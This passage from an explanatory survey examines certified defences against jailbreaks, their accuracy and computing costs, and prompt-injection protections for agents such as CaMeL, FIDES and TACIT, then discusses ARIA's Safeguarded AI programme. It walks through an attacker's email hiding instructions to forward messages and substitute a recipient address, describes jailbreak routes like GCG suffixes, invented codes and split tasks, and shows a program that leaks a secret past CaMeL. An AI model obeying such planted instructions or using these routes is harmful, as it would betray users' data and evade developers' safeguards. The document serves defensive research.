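A certificate for the model's answers avoids many of these difficulties because it doesn't need a ball around the prompt. Domain certification, for example, limits the probability of any given answer, whatever the user types. But someone still has to specify which answers are forbidden, so the main obstacle becomes the lack of a formula for H.

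Some researchers think preventing misuse of a language model should be easier than making an image classifier robust. A classifier has to answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of harmless questions.

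A program can check text against an exact list of forbidden phrases, but an attacker can use other words. Glukhov and colleagues show that a model that follows instructions can even write its answer in a code the user invented, and they argue that no general procedure can decide whether a text conceals forbidden content.

A developer could instead use a neural network as the judge and define H as its verdict. This definition is mathematically exact because the judge's weights fix every verdict, and a sufficiently powerful verifier could prove that the model never gives an answer the judge flags. But the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the judge misses. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence uses the same judge that researchers use to evaluate it. If the defence blocks every answer the judge flags, it gets a perfect score even if the judge misses dangerous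 answers.

To settle the dispute, a definition of misuse would have to classify an answer the same way however it is worded. It would have to apply to several answers together, since harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole, and depend on context, since the same text can be dangerous in one setting and useful in another. It would also have to be harder for an attacker to fool than the model it protects.

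Researchers could test a proposed definition by having specialists attack a model with new methods, including paraphrase, invented codes and divided tasks. Other specialists would judge the outputs without seeing how they were classified under the definition. If the judgments and classifications agreed in nearly every case, Rando and colleagues' main objection would no longer apply in that area, and the remaining problem would be to prove the property for every prompt. Agreement seems most likely on narrow questions, such as whether a text contains a genetic sequence from a fixed list. For advice in general, specialists may disagree about what is harmful, and then no definition could match all their judgments.

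## What a guarantee costs in capability and computing

A certificate that covers only some attacks could still be worth having if it barely reduced a model's capability and needed little extra computing. According to Mangal and colleagues, many researchers believe this isn't possible because accuracy, robustness and certification conflict. If so, developers may have left certificates out simply because certified systems are too weak or too slow to sell.

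### Certified accuracy on images

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while ordinary networks of the same type labelled about 76% of unaltered photographs correctly.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They placed a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier that scored about 88% by itself. The gap between certified and ordinary accuracy had narrowed from 27 points to 17 in three years.

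Progress was slower on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255. In 2018, the interval method of Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% of the test images. Six years later, the best figure from Mao and colleagues, quoted above, was about 35%.

| Test | Year | Ordinary network, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 2019 | about 76% | 49% |
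| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 2022 | about 88% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 2018 | about 95% | about 32% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 2024 | 95% or more | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 2024 | 95% or more | 64% |

The last two columns measure different things. Certified accuracy allows for the worst attack within the radius, under which an ordinary network would score close to zero. Users who aren't attacking the network would instead notice its accuracy on unaltered images, which was only 54% for the certified network at 8/255.

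### Where the accuracy goes

Certified training is a strong form of regularisation, meaning that it keeps a network simpler than its training examples alone would make it. This reduces accuracy. In Mao and colleagues' results at 8/255, the certified network was 24 points less accurate on unaltered images than the adversarially trained one, and hardly better at resisting attack. Its only substantial advantage was that its robustness could be proved.

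Loose bounds can make the regularisation harsher than the task requires. Lipschitz certificates usually multiply together one bound for each layer, so the errors multiply too. If every layer's bound is 10% too high, the bound for 48 layers is about 97 times too high and the certified radius is about 97 times too small. Training then has to suppress a sensitivity that the network doesn't have. Mangal and colleagues describe a design that avoids some of this looseness by making one branch of each block linear, which makes the bound tight but reduces the range of functions the network can express.

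Smoothing loses accuracy because noise removes information from the input. A denoiser can fill in plausible detail, which is how Carlini and colleagues gained so much accuracy, but it can't recover what the noise removed. Robey and colleagues saw a similar effect in text. When SmoothLLM altered a large share of a prompt's characters, the language model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Some automatic judges classified this reply as a jailbreak, so more noise sometimes appeared to make the defence worse.

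A loose bound can also reduce a model's usefulness after training, if a service withholds every answer that lacks a certificate. Mao and colleagues' certified network for changes of 2/255 labelled 78.8% of images correctly, but only 64.4% were also certified, so the service would withhold correct labels for 14.4% of images. Attacks changed the label on 11.1% of images, which therefore could not be certified even with exact bounds, so loose bounds account for at most the remaining 3.3 points. With the adversarially trained network, the service would withhold nearly everything. Certified training removes most of the loss from loose bounds but lowers ordinary accuracy.

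### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Mangal and colleagues argue that none of these losses is necessary in principle if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose all harmless inputs lie at 0 on a line and all harmful ones at 1. If an attacker can move an input by 0.4, harmless inputs can reach 0.4 and harmful ones 0.6, so a classifier that divides the line at 0.5 still labels every input correctly. If the attacker can move inputs by 0.6, both kinds can reach 0.5, and no classifier can label both correctly there.

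Leino's theorem assumes this separation of at least 2ε. Mangal and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that standard image datasets meet the condition.

The main theoretical objection comes from Tsipras and colleagues (2019), who proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple statistical model. Mangal and colleagues reply that natural inputs with different correct labels can be arbitrarily close in that model, or even identical, so nobody should expect robustness there. This is a good reply for photographs, but Mangal and colleagues also accept that there is always a trade-off when the classes are not separated, and the classes of requests to a language model are probably not separated.

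The weapon request and the harmless request for a wooden table differ by only two words. Even identical prompts can call for different responses depending on who sends them, since OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted security researchers help that they refuse to other customers. Any filter that uses only the text will get some of these cases wrong, with or without a certificate. But an ordinary filter can at least treat the weapon and the table differently, whereas a certificate that covers two replaced words requires the filter to treat them alike. Some loss of usefulness is therefore unavoidable for text, and its size has to be measured.

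### What smoothing does to a model's answers

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. With 5% of the characters altered and 20 copies of each prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and Llama 2 lost about a quarter of its margin above chance. On a test of following instructions, scores fell steadily as the share of altered characters rose.

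Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that performed as well on the instruction test as the undefended model. It treats a prompt as a jailbreak only if every altered copy produces a harmful answer, and otherwise returns the model's answer to the original prompt. Taken literally, this rule would give no protection, because when the altered copies of an attack prompt lead to refusals, it returns the answer to the unaltered attack. They report robustness similar to that of the standard version, so the description probably leaves something out. Their certificate applies to the ordinary majority vote, not to this variant.

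Rewording a prompt should do less damage than changing its characters at random. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* uses rewording and trains a small network to choose among several kinds. It reports the best balance of robustness and usefulness among the defences it compared, on two instruction-following datasets.

Cheng and colleagues hide tokens at random instead of changing characters. They report 94.1% accuracy on harmless tasks with their method, compared with 74.3% for SmoothLLM, 88.5% for erase-and-check and 96.5% for the undefended model. They set SmoothLLM's noise to match the share of tokens that their method hides. SmoothLLM therefore presumably changed much more of the text than the 5% of characters it changed in the PIQA test, which may explain why it lost 22 points of accuracy here and about six on PIQA.

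A more serious problem is that the 94.1% comes from the setting with 70% of the tokens visible, where the proof certifies nothing. Of the three settings in that comparison, only the one with 30% visible can certify robustness to even one replaced token. That setting's benign accuracy is 68.2%, lower than SmoothLLM's.

Cheng and colleagues also report scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, for a wider range of settings. The last column below gives the largest radius that the condition in their proof allows, even if every copy votes the same way:

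| Tokens visible | MMLU score | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 40% | 62.4% | 18 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |

A certificate for three replaced tokens lowers accuracy by about 20 points compared with the bottom row, and one for six leaves the model only nine points above guessing. Cheng and colleagues say they measure benign accuracy with MMLU, but the table's MMLU score at 70% visible is 67.9%, not the headline 94.1%, and they do not explain the difference.

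These losses arise because the same noisy copies determine the model's answers to ordinary questions. If a developer smooths only a separate safety filter, as Chen and colleagues did with their detectors, the main model still receives the full prompt and its answers are as good as before. The drawbacks are then false alarms and extra computing.

### False alarms from erase-and-check

Erase-and-check does not change the main model, and it seems to raise few false alarms. Kumar and colleagues report that, with DistilBERT as the filter, it labelled 98.3% of safe prompts correctly when an attacker could insert up to 20 or 30 tokens in one block. When they used Llama 2 as the filter, accuracy and running time deteriorated so much in this mode that they stopped at 12 tokens.

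The DistilBERT test used 120 safe prompts, so 98.3% means two false alarms. With so few prompts, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. ChatGPT wrote the prompts, and they may be easier or harder to classify than what real customers type.

Even a 2% refusal rate on harmless prompts would be high for a large service. Anthropic reported that its first practical Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and that their successor refuses 0.05%. For every million harmless prompts, a 0.05% rate means 500 refusals and a 2% rate means 20,000. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different sets of prompts, but a fortyfold difference is large enough to matter.

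Some of this difference may come from the filters rather than the certificate. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on a few hundred examples, while Anthropic's filters had far more training data. A better filter would raise fewer false alarms in erase-and-check. If a filter had a false alarm rate of 0.05% on each version of a prompt and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions would give a rate of about 1%. Neighbouring versions are nearly identical, so the errors would tend to occur together and the real rate would probably be lower. Nobody has published erase-and-check's false alarm rate with a filter as good as those that developers deploy.

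### Computing per prompt

How much computing a certificate needs depends mainly on where the attacker may add tokens. Suppose a user sends a prompt of 100 tokens and gets an answer of 300. As a rough rule, the computing grows with the size of the model and the number of tokens it handles. A filter with 1% of the main model's size that reads the prompt once then adds 0.01 × 100/400, or 0.25%, to the cost of the exchange. The table shows the extra cost for several certificates and filter sizes, treating every version as if it had the full 100 tokens:

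| Certificate | Filter calls | Filter 0.1% of main model | Filter 1% | Filter 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, filter runs once | 1 | 0.025% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Up to 20 tokens added at the end | 21 | 0.5% | 5% | 53% |
| Up to 20 tokens added in one block anywhere | 1,811 | 45% | 4.5 times | 45 times |
| Up to 3 tokens added anywhere | 166,751 | 42 times | 417 times | 4,169 times |
| Replaced tokens, using a million noisy copies | 1,000,000 | 250 times | 2,500 times | 25,000 times |

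With a small filter, the certificate for tokens added at the end takes little computing. It could take even less, because the 21 versions to be checked all start with the same words. A filter that reads from left to right could give a verdict after each of the last 21 positions in a single pass. Anthropic's answer filter already updates its verdict with every token, so this design would not be unusual.

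The other certificates soon become impractical. If an attacker can insert a block anywhere in a document of 10,000 tokens, erase-and-check needs 199,811 calls to the filter. Even if the filter uses only 1% as much computation per token as the model, those calls take about 1,900 times as much computation as the exchange itself, assuming a 300-token answer. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, where the added tokens could be anywhere in the prompt, checking each prompt took 0.32 seconds for up to two added tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six.

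SmoothLLM runs the main model on every copy of the prompt, so ten copies take about ten times as much computing as one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider a company that wants attacks like GCG to fail at least 95% of the time against Llama 2. Under their measured assumptions, about ten copies are enough.

The delay a user notices can be much smaller, because a graphics processor can handle several copies at once. In Robey and colleagues' tests, raising the number of copies from two to ten lengthened the time per prompt by roughly 12% to 33%. But a busy service already fills its processors with other customers' prompts, so the extra copies would take up capacity it could otherwise sell.

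Robey and colleagues point out that the attacker needs far more queries than the defence. GCG uses about 256,000 to find one suffix, whereas SmoothLLM typically uses no more than 20 copies per prompt. This comparison understates the computing the defence needs, because the service has to protect every prompt and nearly all of them are harmless. At 19 extra runs each, the service would match the attacker's total after about 13,500 ordinary prompts, and an attacker may be able to reuse the suffix many times.

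Published running times can also exclude the time needed to compute the certificate. Cheng and colleagues report 1.95 seconds per prompt for their method at 70% visible, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model, 2.10 for SmoothLLM and 4.20 for erase-and-check. But their certificates use 100,000 copies, and an 8-billion-parameter model would have to run about 51,000 times a second to process those in 1.95 seconds. The reported time almost certainly refers to a vote among far fewer copies, which may be enough to block attacks but would certify a smaller radius or none.

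Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing and linear relaxation too computationally demanding to use on live queries, and note that researchers usually test smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images to save time. They recommend a Lipschitz check that needs much less computation, but it is not yet available for standard language models.

### What developers already pay

Anthropic's first practical Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. By that standard, calling a filter 21 times would be acceptable if the filter were 1% of the main model's size, which would add about 21%, but not if it were 10%, which would add about 210%.

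The successor suggests that developers do care how much computing a safeguard uses. Anthropic reports that the successor needs about one fortieth of the computing of a simpler design that runs a full classifier on every exchange, mostly because it gives harmless traffic only a light check. Erase-and-check can't save computing this way, because it has to examine every version of a prompt before it can label the prompt safe. It can stop early only when it finds a harmful version, and most prompts have none. If a light check skipped some versions, an attack could get through and the certificate would no longer hold.

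### Documented and inferred reasons

Kumar and colleagues name running time as the main limitation of erase-and-check, their certified defence. They say that many practical applications may not need a certified guarantee and may be better off with a faster method. One alternative they offer removes the token whose absence makes the rest of the prompt look most harmful, and repeats this up to nine times. It caught more than 94% of prompts altered by GCG in less than 0.06 seconds each and mislabelled fewer than 4% of safe prompts. Robey and colleagues call erase-and-check intractable for most jailbreaks because the computation it needs grows with the length of the prompt, although this objection does not apply to tokens added at the end.

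No frontier developer is publicly known to have explained why it doesn't use certificates. The claim that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rejected them because they would add refusals and computing is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic has worked to reduce both, and a developer with these priorities would probably reject a certificate that added 2% to refusals. However, Anthropic also accepted a computing overhead of almost a quarter for filters without any proof, several times what the least computationally demanding certificate would need with a small filter.

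The computation required is thus a good explanation for why deployed safeguards lack certificates against scattered or replaced tokens. Certificates against added suffixes need relatively little computation, so false alarms are a more likely obstacle to their use. The guarantee may also be too narrow to justify even that much computation, since an attacker can simply reword the request.

### A fair test of the cost

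A developer could settle much of this by adding erase-and-check to a filter it already uses and running both versions on the same sample of real traffic. It should first train the filter on shortened harmless prompts, as was done with DistilBERT. The sample would have to be large, because even 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.05% from 0.1% would take tens of thousands of harmless prompts.

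Both versions should also use the same amount of computing. If the certified version makes 21 calls to a small filter, the uncertified one should be a single filter about 21 times as large. Attackers who know the design would then try to get past each version with added text, rewording or any other method.

If the certified version refused at most 0.1 percentage points more harmless prompts and stopped at least as many attacks, lost capability and extra computing would no longer be reasons to leave out this kind of certificate. If it refused one or two points more even with a good filter, that alone could explain why no developer uses it. If the larger uncertified filter stopped more attacks overall, developers would have good reason to use the computing for that filter, even though they could prove nothing about the result.

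## Guarantees placed around the model

A developer can also leave the neural network unverified, assume that attackers will sometimes fool it, and write ordinary software that limits what a fooled model can do. This approach works best for agents, because every tool call passes through code the developer controls.

### One email, step by step

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the problem to the fact that language models receive the user's request and the contents of an email as a single stream of tokens. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the request and ignore instructions in the email.

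In 2023 Willison had proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL keeps this division and adds permissions. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a reminder to that address.
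2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It labels the email as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter checks that the answer has the form of an email address and labels it untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before anything goes out, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

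Suppose an attacker wrote that email and hid two instructions in it. The first tells the agent to forward all the user's messages to the attacker. This fails because the program has no such step and the privileged model never receives the instruction. The second gives the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model may well return that address, and in Willison's original design the reminder would then go to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter instead detects an unknown address that came from untrusted text, so it stops and asks the user.

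### What CaMeL guarantees

If the user's request is honest, the policies are right and the interpreter works as intended, untrusted text cannot make the agent call a tool that the program doesn't call, and a value from untrusted text cannot reach a tool unless a policy allows it. This holds however persuasive the text is, so nobody has to define a norm ball or recognise an attack.

The guarantee doesn't make the agent's answers correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that an agent summarising a document that contains a planted instruction may repeat the instruction in its summary, and a person reading the summary may then follow it.

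CaMeL also has no proof that its interpreter enforces the rules in every case. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe programs that get past it. One of them uses two public variables, "rich" and "tmp", which both start as true:

- If the account balance is above a threshold, set tmp to false.
- If tmp is true, set rich to false.
- If rich is true, send an email.

When the balance is high, the program never sets `rich` to `false`, so it sends the email and the recipient learns that the balance is high. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a secret affects a line that runs. Here the secret prevented a line from running, so `rich` still counts as public. An attacker who controls only incoming text would have trouble getting the privileged model to write such a program, but that is a judgement about the model's behaviour, and the design was supposed to remove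 the need for such judgements.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and proved a property called noninterference, which roughly means that changing a secret cannot change what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the language model. It treats the model as a source of random answers, so it holds regardless of the model's size or training.

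### Completed tasks on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated work in banking, office software, chat and travel. It measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how many hidden instructions succeed. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with its policy checks on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports running an adapted CaMeL on all 97 tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the same benchmark to compare two other policies, one from FIDES, a Microsoft design that also labels data, and one that tracks where data came from. Both ran on top of a simple filter that limits which tools the agent may use.

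| Comparison | Protection | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% |
| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% |
| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | Garby and colleagues' agent | 75.0% |
| All 97 tasks | CaMeL, adapted | 29.9% |
| All 97 tasks | SecureClaw | 60.8% |
| Policy comparison | Tool filter and FIDES policy | 33.2% |
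| Policy comparison | Tool filter and data-origin policy | 62.5% |
| Policy comparison | Tool filter alone | 83.7% |

In the run on all 97 tasks, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. The two banking runs of CaMeL both use the two-model design, so the difference between them measures the effect of the policy checks, not of CaMeL as a whole. The 37.5% comes from only 16 different tasks, so its 95% margin of error is about 27 percentage points either way. Tallam and Miller give a much higher figure, 67%, for CaMeL's original evaluation. A competitor ran the adapted version, and these systems are sensitive to the choice of model and setup. Still, strict labels led to completion rates of 30% to 38% in three separate comparisons, so a large loss of usefulness is fairly credible.

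Many useful tasks need data flows that strict labels forbid. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the amount and the payee come from a document that somebody else wrote. Garby and colleagues let the privileged model declare in its plan, before the agent reads any outside text, that the agent may use certain untrusted data for a certain purpose. Their agent then resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the declaration, the system blocks both this attack and the legitimate payment, because labels record where a bill came from but can't show whether it is genuine.

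Much of the protection comes from fixing the plan in advance. In about two thirds of the pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call or a file that the plan never uses. But not every plan provides this protection. For a task that required following a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model in CaMeL wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With the policy checks off, an attacker could therefore use the file to choose which tool was called.

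### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL takes its plan from the user's request, so it has to trust that request. If a user asks for malicious code, the privileged model may refuse, but the interpreter won't block the request. The group that misused Claude Code for espionage in 2025 gave its orders as the user, so CaMeL would have treated them as legitimate. Tallam and Miller propose screening the user's prompt first, which brings back a safety filter with no guarantee.

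A guarantee can hold against a hostile request if the harm consists of gaining access to something the developer can lock away. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT, in which the agent writes its actions as Scala programs. Classified files arrive in a sealed container. The agent can apply a function to the contents, but the result stays sealed, and the compiler rejects any function that could write a file, use the network or communicate in some other way. A separate, trusted language model can summarise the contents, and its summary also stays sealed.

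Odersky and colleagues tried 11 hostile requests. Five simply demanded secrets, and six impersonated someone with authority. When the files were sealed, none of the requests got a secret into the agent's output. When they were not, two worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and eight against MiniMax M2.5, which has weaker safety training. TACIT protects secrets from the agent and the company that hosts its model, but not from a person at the user's own terminal, where it deliberately displays them. It also doesn't cover leaks through timing or through outside programs that the agent is allowed to start.

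The typed language itself doesn't seem to make agents much worse at completing tasks. Agents that used it completed 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more customer service tasks than agents that called tools in the usual way, and slightly fewer programming tasks (41.7% against 43.3%).

Designs of this kind protect the user's data and accounts from attackers, but developers need the safeguards described earlier mainly for users who are themselves the attackers. These designs would not stop a user from getting a dangerous recipe that the model learned in training, because the recipe is not in a separate file that they could block access to.

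### Microsoft's release

At least one large developer has released such a design. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was now part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES gives every piece of content one label for whether it is trusted and another for whether it is private, and the labels follow the data through each tool call. Microsoft says most agents in production rely instead on a defensive instruction to the model or a handwritten list of permitted actions.

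Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent. In one scenario, a stranger posts a public request for the agent to copy information from a private code repository into a public comment. The copied information keeps its "private" label, so a policy can block the agent from publishing it.

The release is evidence that a company will ship strict rules when they protect something it can name, but it is weaker evidence about proofs. According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one agent loop, but its protection of secrets deliberately ignores some indirect leaks, including those that occur when a secret affects which branch a program takes. A theorem about a research design also doesn't automatically apply to released code, and customers may not switch on a feature that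 a toolkit includes.

### From tools to the physical world

CaMeL's policies cover data and tools. Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024, extends the idea to an AI system's effects on the world, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model can omit anything irrelevant to the specification. As a precaution, it should where possible allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

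A water tank shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 litres, and the specification is that it must not overflow. It now contains 800 litres. The world model puts the inflow at between 2 and 5 litres a second. An AI system proposes to pump out p litres a second for the next minute. The verifier approves the proposal if the tank is safe even at the highest inflow:

800 + 60 × 5 − 60p ≤ 1,000.

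Any p of about 1.67 or more passes, however the AI system chose it.

### ARIA's change of direction

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, started in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was for AI systems to work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers".

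That plan has changed a good deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

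ARIA then dropped the second round of its physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. The programme had hoped to show that a verified way of using AI would be much safer than general chat access. ARIA said it changed course because this plan assumed that developers might not make dangerous models openly available, an assumption it now considers false. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027, and Dalrymple advises it.

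The present aim is to let large numbers of AI agents write software together with proofs that it is correct. A small, trusted program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. An earlier American military research programme, HACMS, used verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann notes that the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by testers.

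### The wrong world model

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about the physical world require knowledge nobody has. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, engineers could rarely measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees.

The proof about the tank has the same problem. It was valid, but it assumed that the inflow would never exceed 5 litres a second. If a burst main sends in 8 litres a second, a pump running at the approved 1.67 would leave 1,180 litres in a tank that holds 1,000.

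Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks some proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

Human behaviour is even harder to model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is Ammann's reply to Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and others. One commenter on it asks how anyone could write a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that an AI system will not exploit that psychology. The commenter also asks how much economically valuable work would be left if such systems were restricted to tasks that people can verify.

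Steve Omohundro, one of the proponents, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points in a reply beneath *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He draws a different conclusion because he expects far more powerful adversaries within a decade and AI systems with much greater mathematical ability. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, objects to Dickson's claim that advocates promise a failure rate of zero, since a specification can instead put a limit on the probability of harm. This correction is fair, but the probabilities come from the world model, and someone still has to justify them.

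Researchers can also try to measure how wrong a model is. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which AI systems learn a model of their surroundings with a measurable error. A verifier could allow for that error, much as Murray's certifier allows for rounding. However, the measurement applies only to the conditions under which it was made, and an attacker would look for other conditions.

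Ammann's plan includes a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system runs. This seems useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. A critic commenting on the answer to critiques disagrees, and thinks a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. In the tank, an inflow of 8 litres a second would use up the spare 200 litres in about 32 seconds, which is enough time for a sensor to open an emergency drain. A monitor is much less useful for harms that happen quickly or that no sensor can detect, such as the gradual manipulation of a person.

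ARIA's move to cybersecurity avoids much of Dickson's objection. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* argues that a purely digital attack consists of bits sent to code running on hardware, which limits what a defender must model. But the move also means the programme will do little to show whether Dickson is right about physics and biology.

### Where the difficulties go

Guarantees around the model avoid the problem of network size. CaMeL's interpreter is the same for a model with a billion parameters and one with a trillion. The rest of the system still has to be small or well organised. Ammann acknowledges that the work of proof has scaled badly with the size of the software, and is betting that AI can do this work. If a neural network controls a physical process directly, with no separate check on each action, some of the limits on verifying networks apply again.

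Placing guarantees around the model mostly moves the specification problem elsewhere. For an agent, somebody has to decide which recipients to trust and which data may reach which tool. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. For a physical system, somebody has to write the world model and the specification, and Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Those specs and assumptions are still easier to inspect than billions of weights. But guarantees around the model don't make harmful text any easier to specify.

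These guarantees also have drawbacks. Agents complete fewer tasks under strict policies. CaMeL may also need many calls to the quarantined model, and Tallam and Miller estimate that reviewing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Users have to approve exceptions to the policies, and Willison worries that people who see such requests constantly will grow tired and approve them without reading, which would undermine the guarantee. Tallam and Miller would allow low-risk actions after a basic check and require strict approval only for steps such as sending money.

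### Tests on real tasks and physical systems

A company could test enforced permissions for agents by giving two groups of customers the same assistant, with the permissions enforced for only one group. Somebody would write the policies before seeing the tasks, and attackers who know the design would control some of the incoming emails and documents. If the protected assistant completed nearly as many tasks as the unprotected one, rarely asked for approval and never broke a policy, the low AgentDojo scores would look like a fault of early designs. If it completed half as many, most companies would probably loosen the rules until the guarantee covered little.

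Guaranteed Safe AI also needs a physical test. An AI system could manage part of an electricity network under a stated limit on the probability of failure, while an independent team chose the disturbances without consulting whoever wrote the world model. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets even a modest limit of one failure in 1,000 trials, it would have to complete about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The monitor would also have to detect any disturbance outside the world model early enough for a backup to take over.

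## What the case teaches about choosing research directions

ARIA changed its plans within about two years because an assumption behind them had failed. The same thing happened more slowly to researchers on certified robustness, who began with image classifiers before public concern moved to chat models and agents. Several of them have since drawn conflicting lessons about how to choose a research problem.

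### How the target changed

A certificate for an image classifier relies on three assumptions: each input has one correct label, the attacker can change the input only a little, and an attack consists of a single input. Few of these hold for later systems:

| Target | Milestone | One correct label | Limited change | Single input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | adversarial examples, 2013 | yes | assumed | yes |
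| Chat models | GCG suffixes, 2023 | no, people disagree about harm | no | no, conversations have many turns |
| Agents with tools | AgentDojo, 2024 | often, a forbidden action is easy to recognise | no | no, one task can take many tool calls |

Long before chat models became popular, researchers had reason to doubt that real attackers are limited to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked in 2018 for a real attacker confined to undetectable changes and found none, but interest in adversarial examples kept growing. A reading list by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, mentions more than 1,000 papers. His full list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, and the university's continuation added 2,806 in the following year. These totals include attacks and defences of every kind, and a classifier chose the recent entries,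 so they are only a rough guide to how much work assumed a norm ball.

Researchers noticed the problem sooner with language models. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues explained why a limit on visible changes makes no sense for jailbreaks, and Glukhov and colleagues described users who split a forbidden task into harmless questions. By February 2025, two groups had independently published long lists of assumptions that no longer held.

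The first assumption partly holds again for agents. Anyone can check whether an agent sent an email to a stranger, and Rando and colleagues accept that in such cases it is often clear whether an attack succeeded. This probably helps explain why guarantees such as CaMeL's appeared for agents within a few years, while nobody has a comparable guarantee for harmful advice.

Rando and colleagues describe a similar change in machine unlearning. The goal was once to remove the influence of one training example, so that the result was indistinguishable from a model that had never seen it. That problem has exact solutions. For language models, researchers now want to remove whole subjects, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and there is no exact test of whether they have succeeded.

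### Avoiding problems that contain adversarial examples

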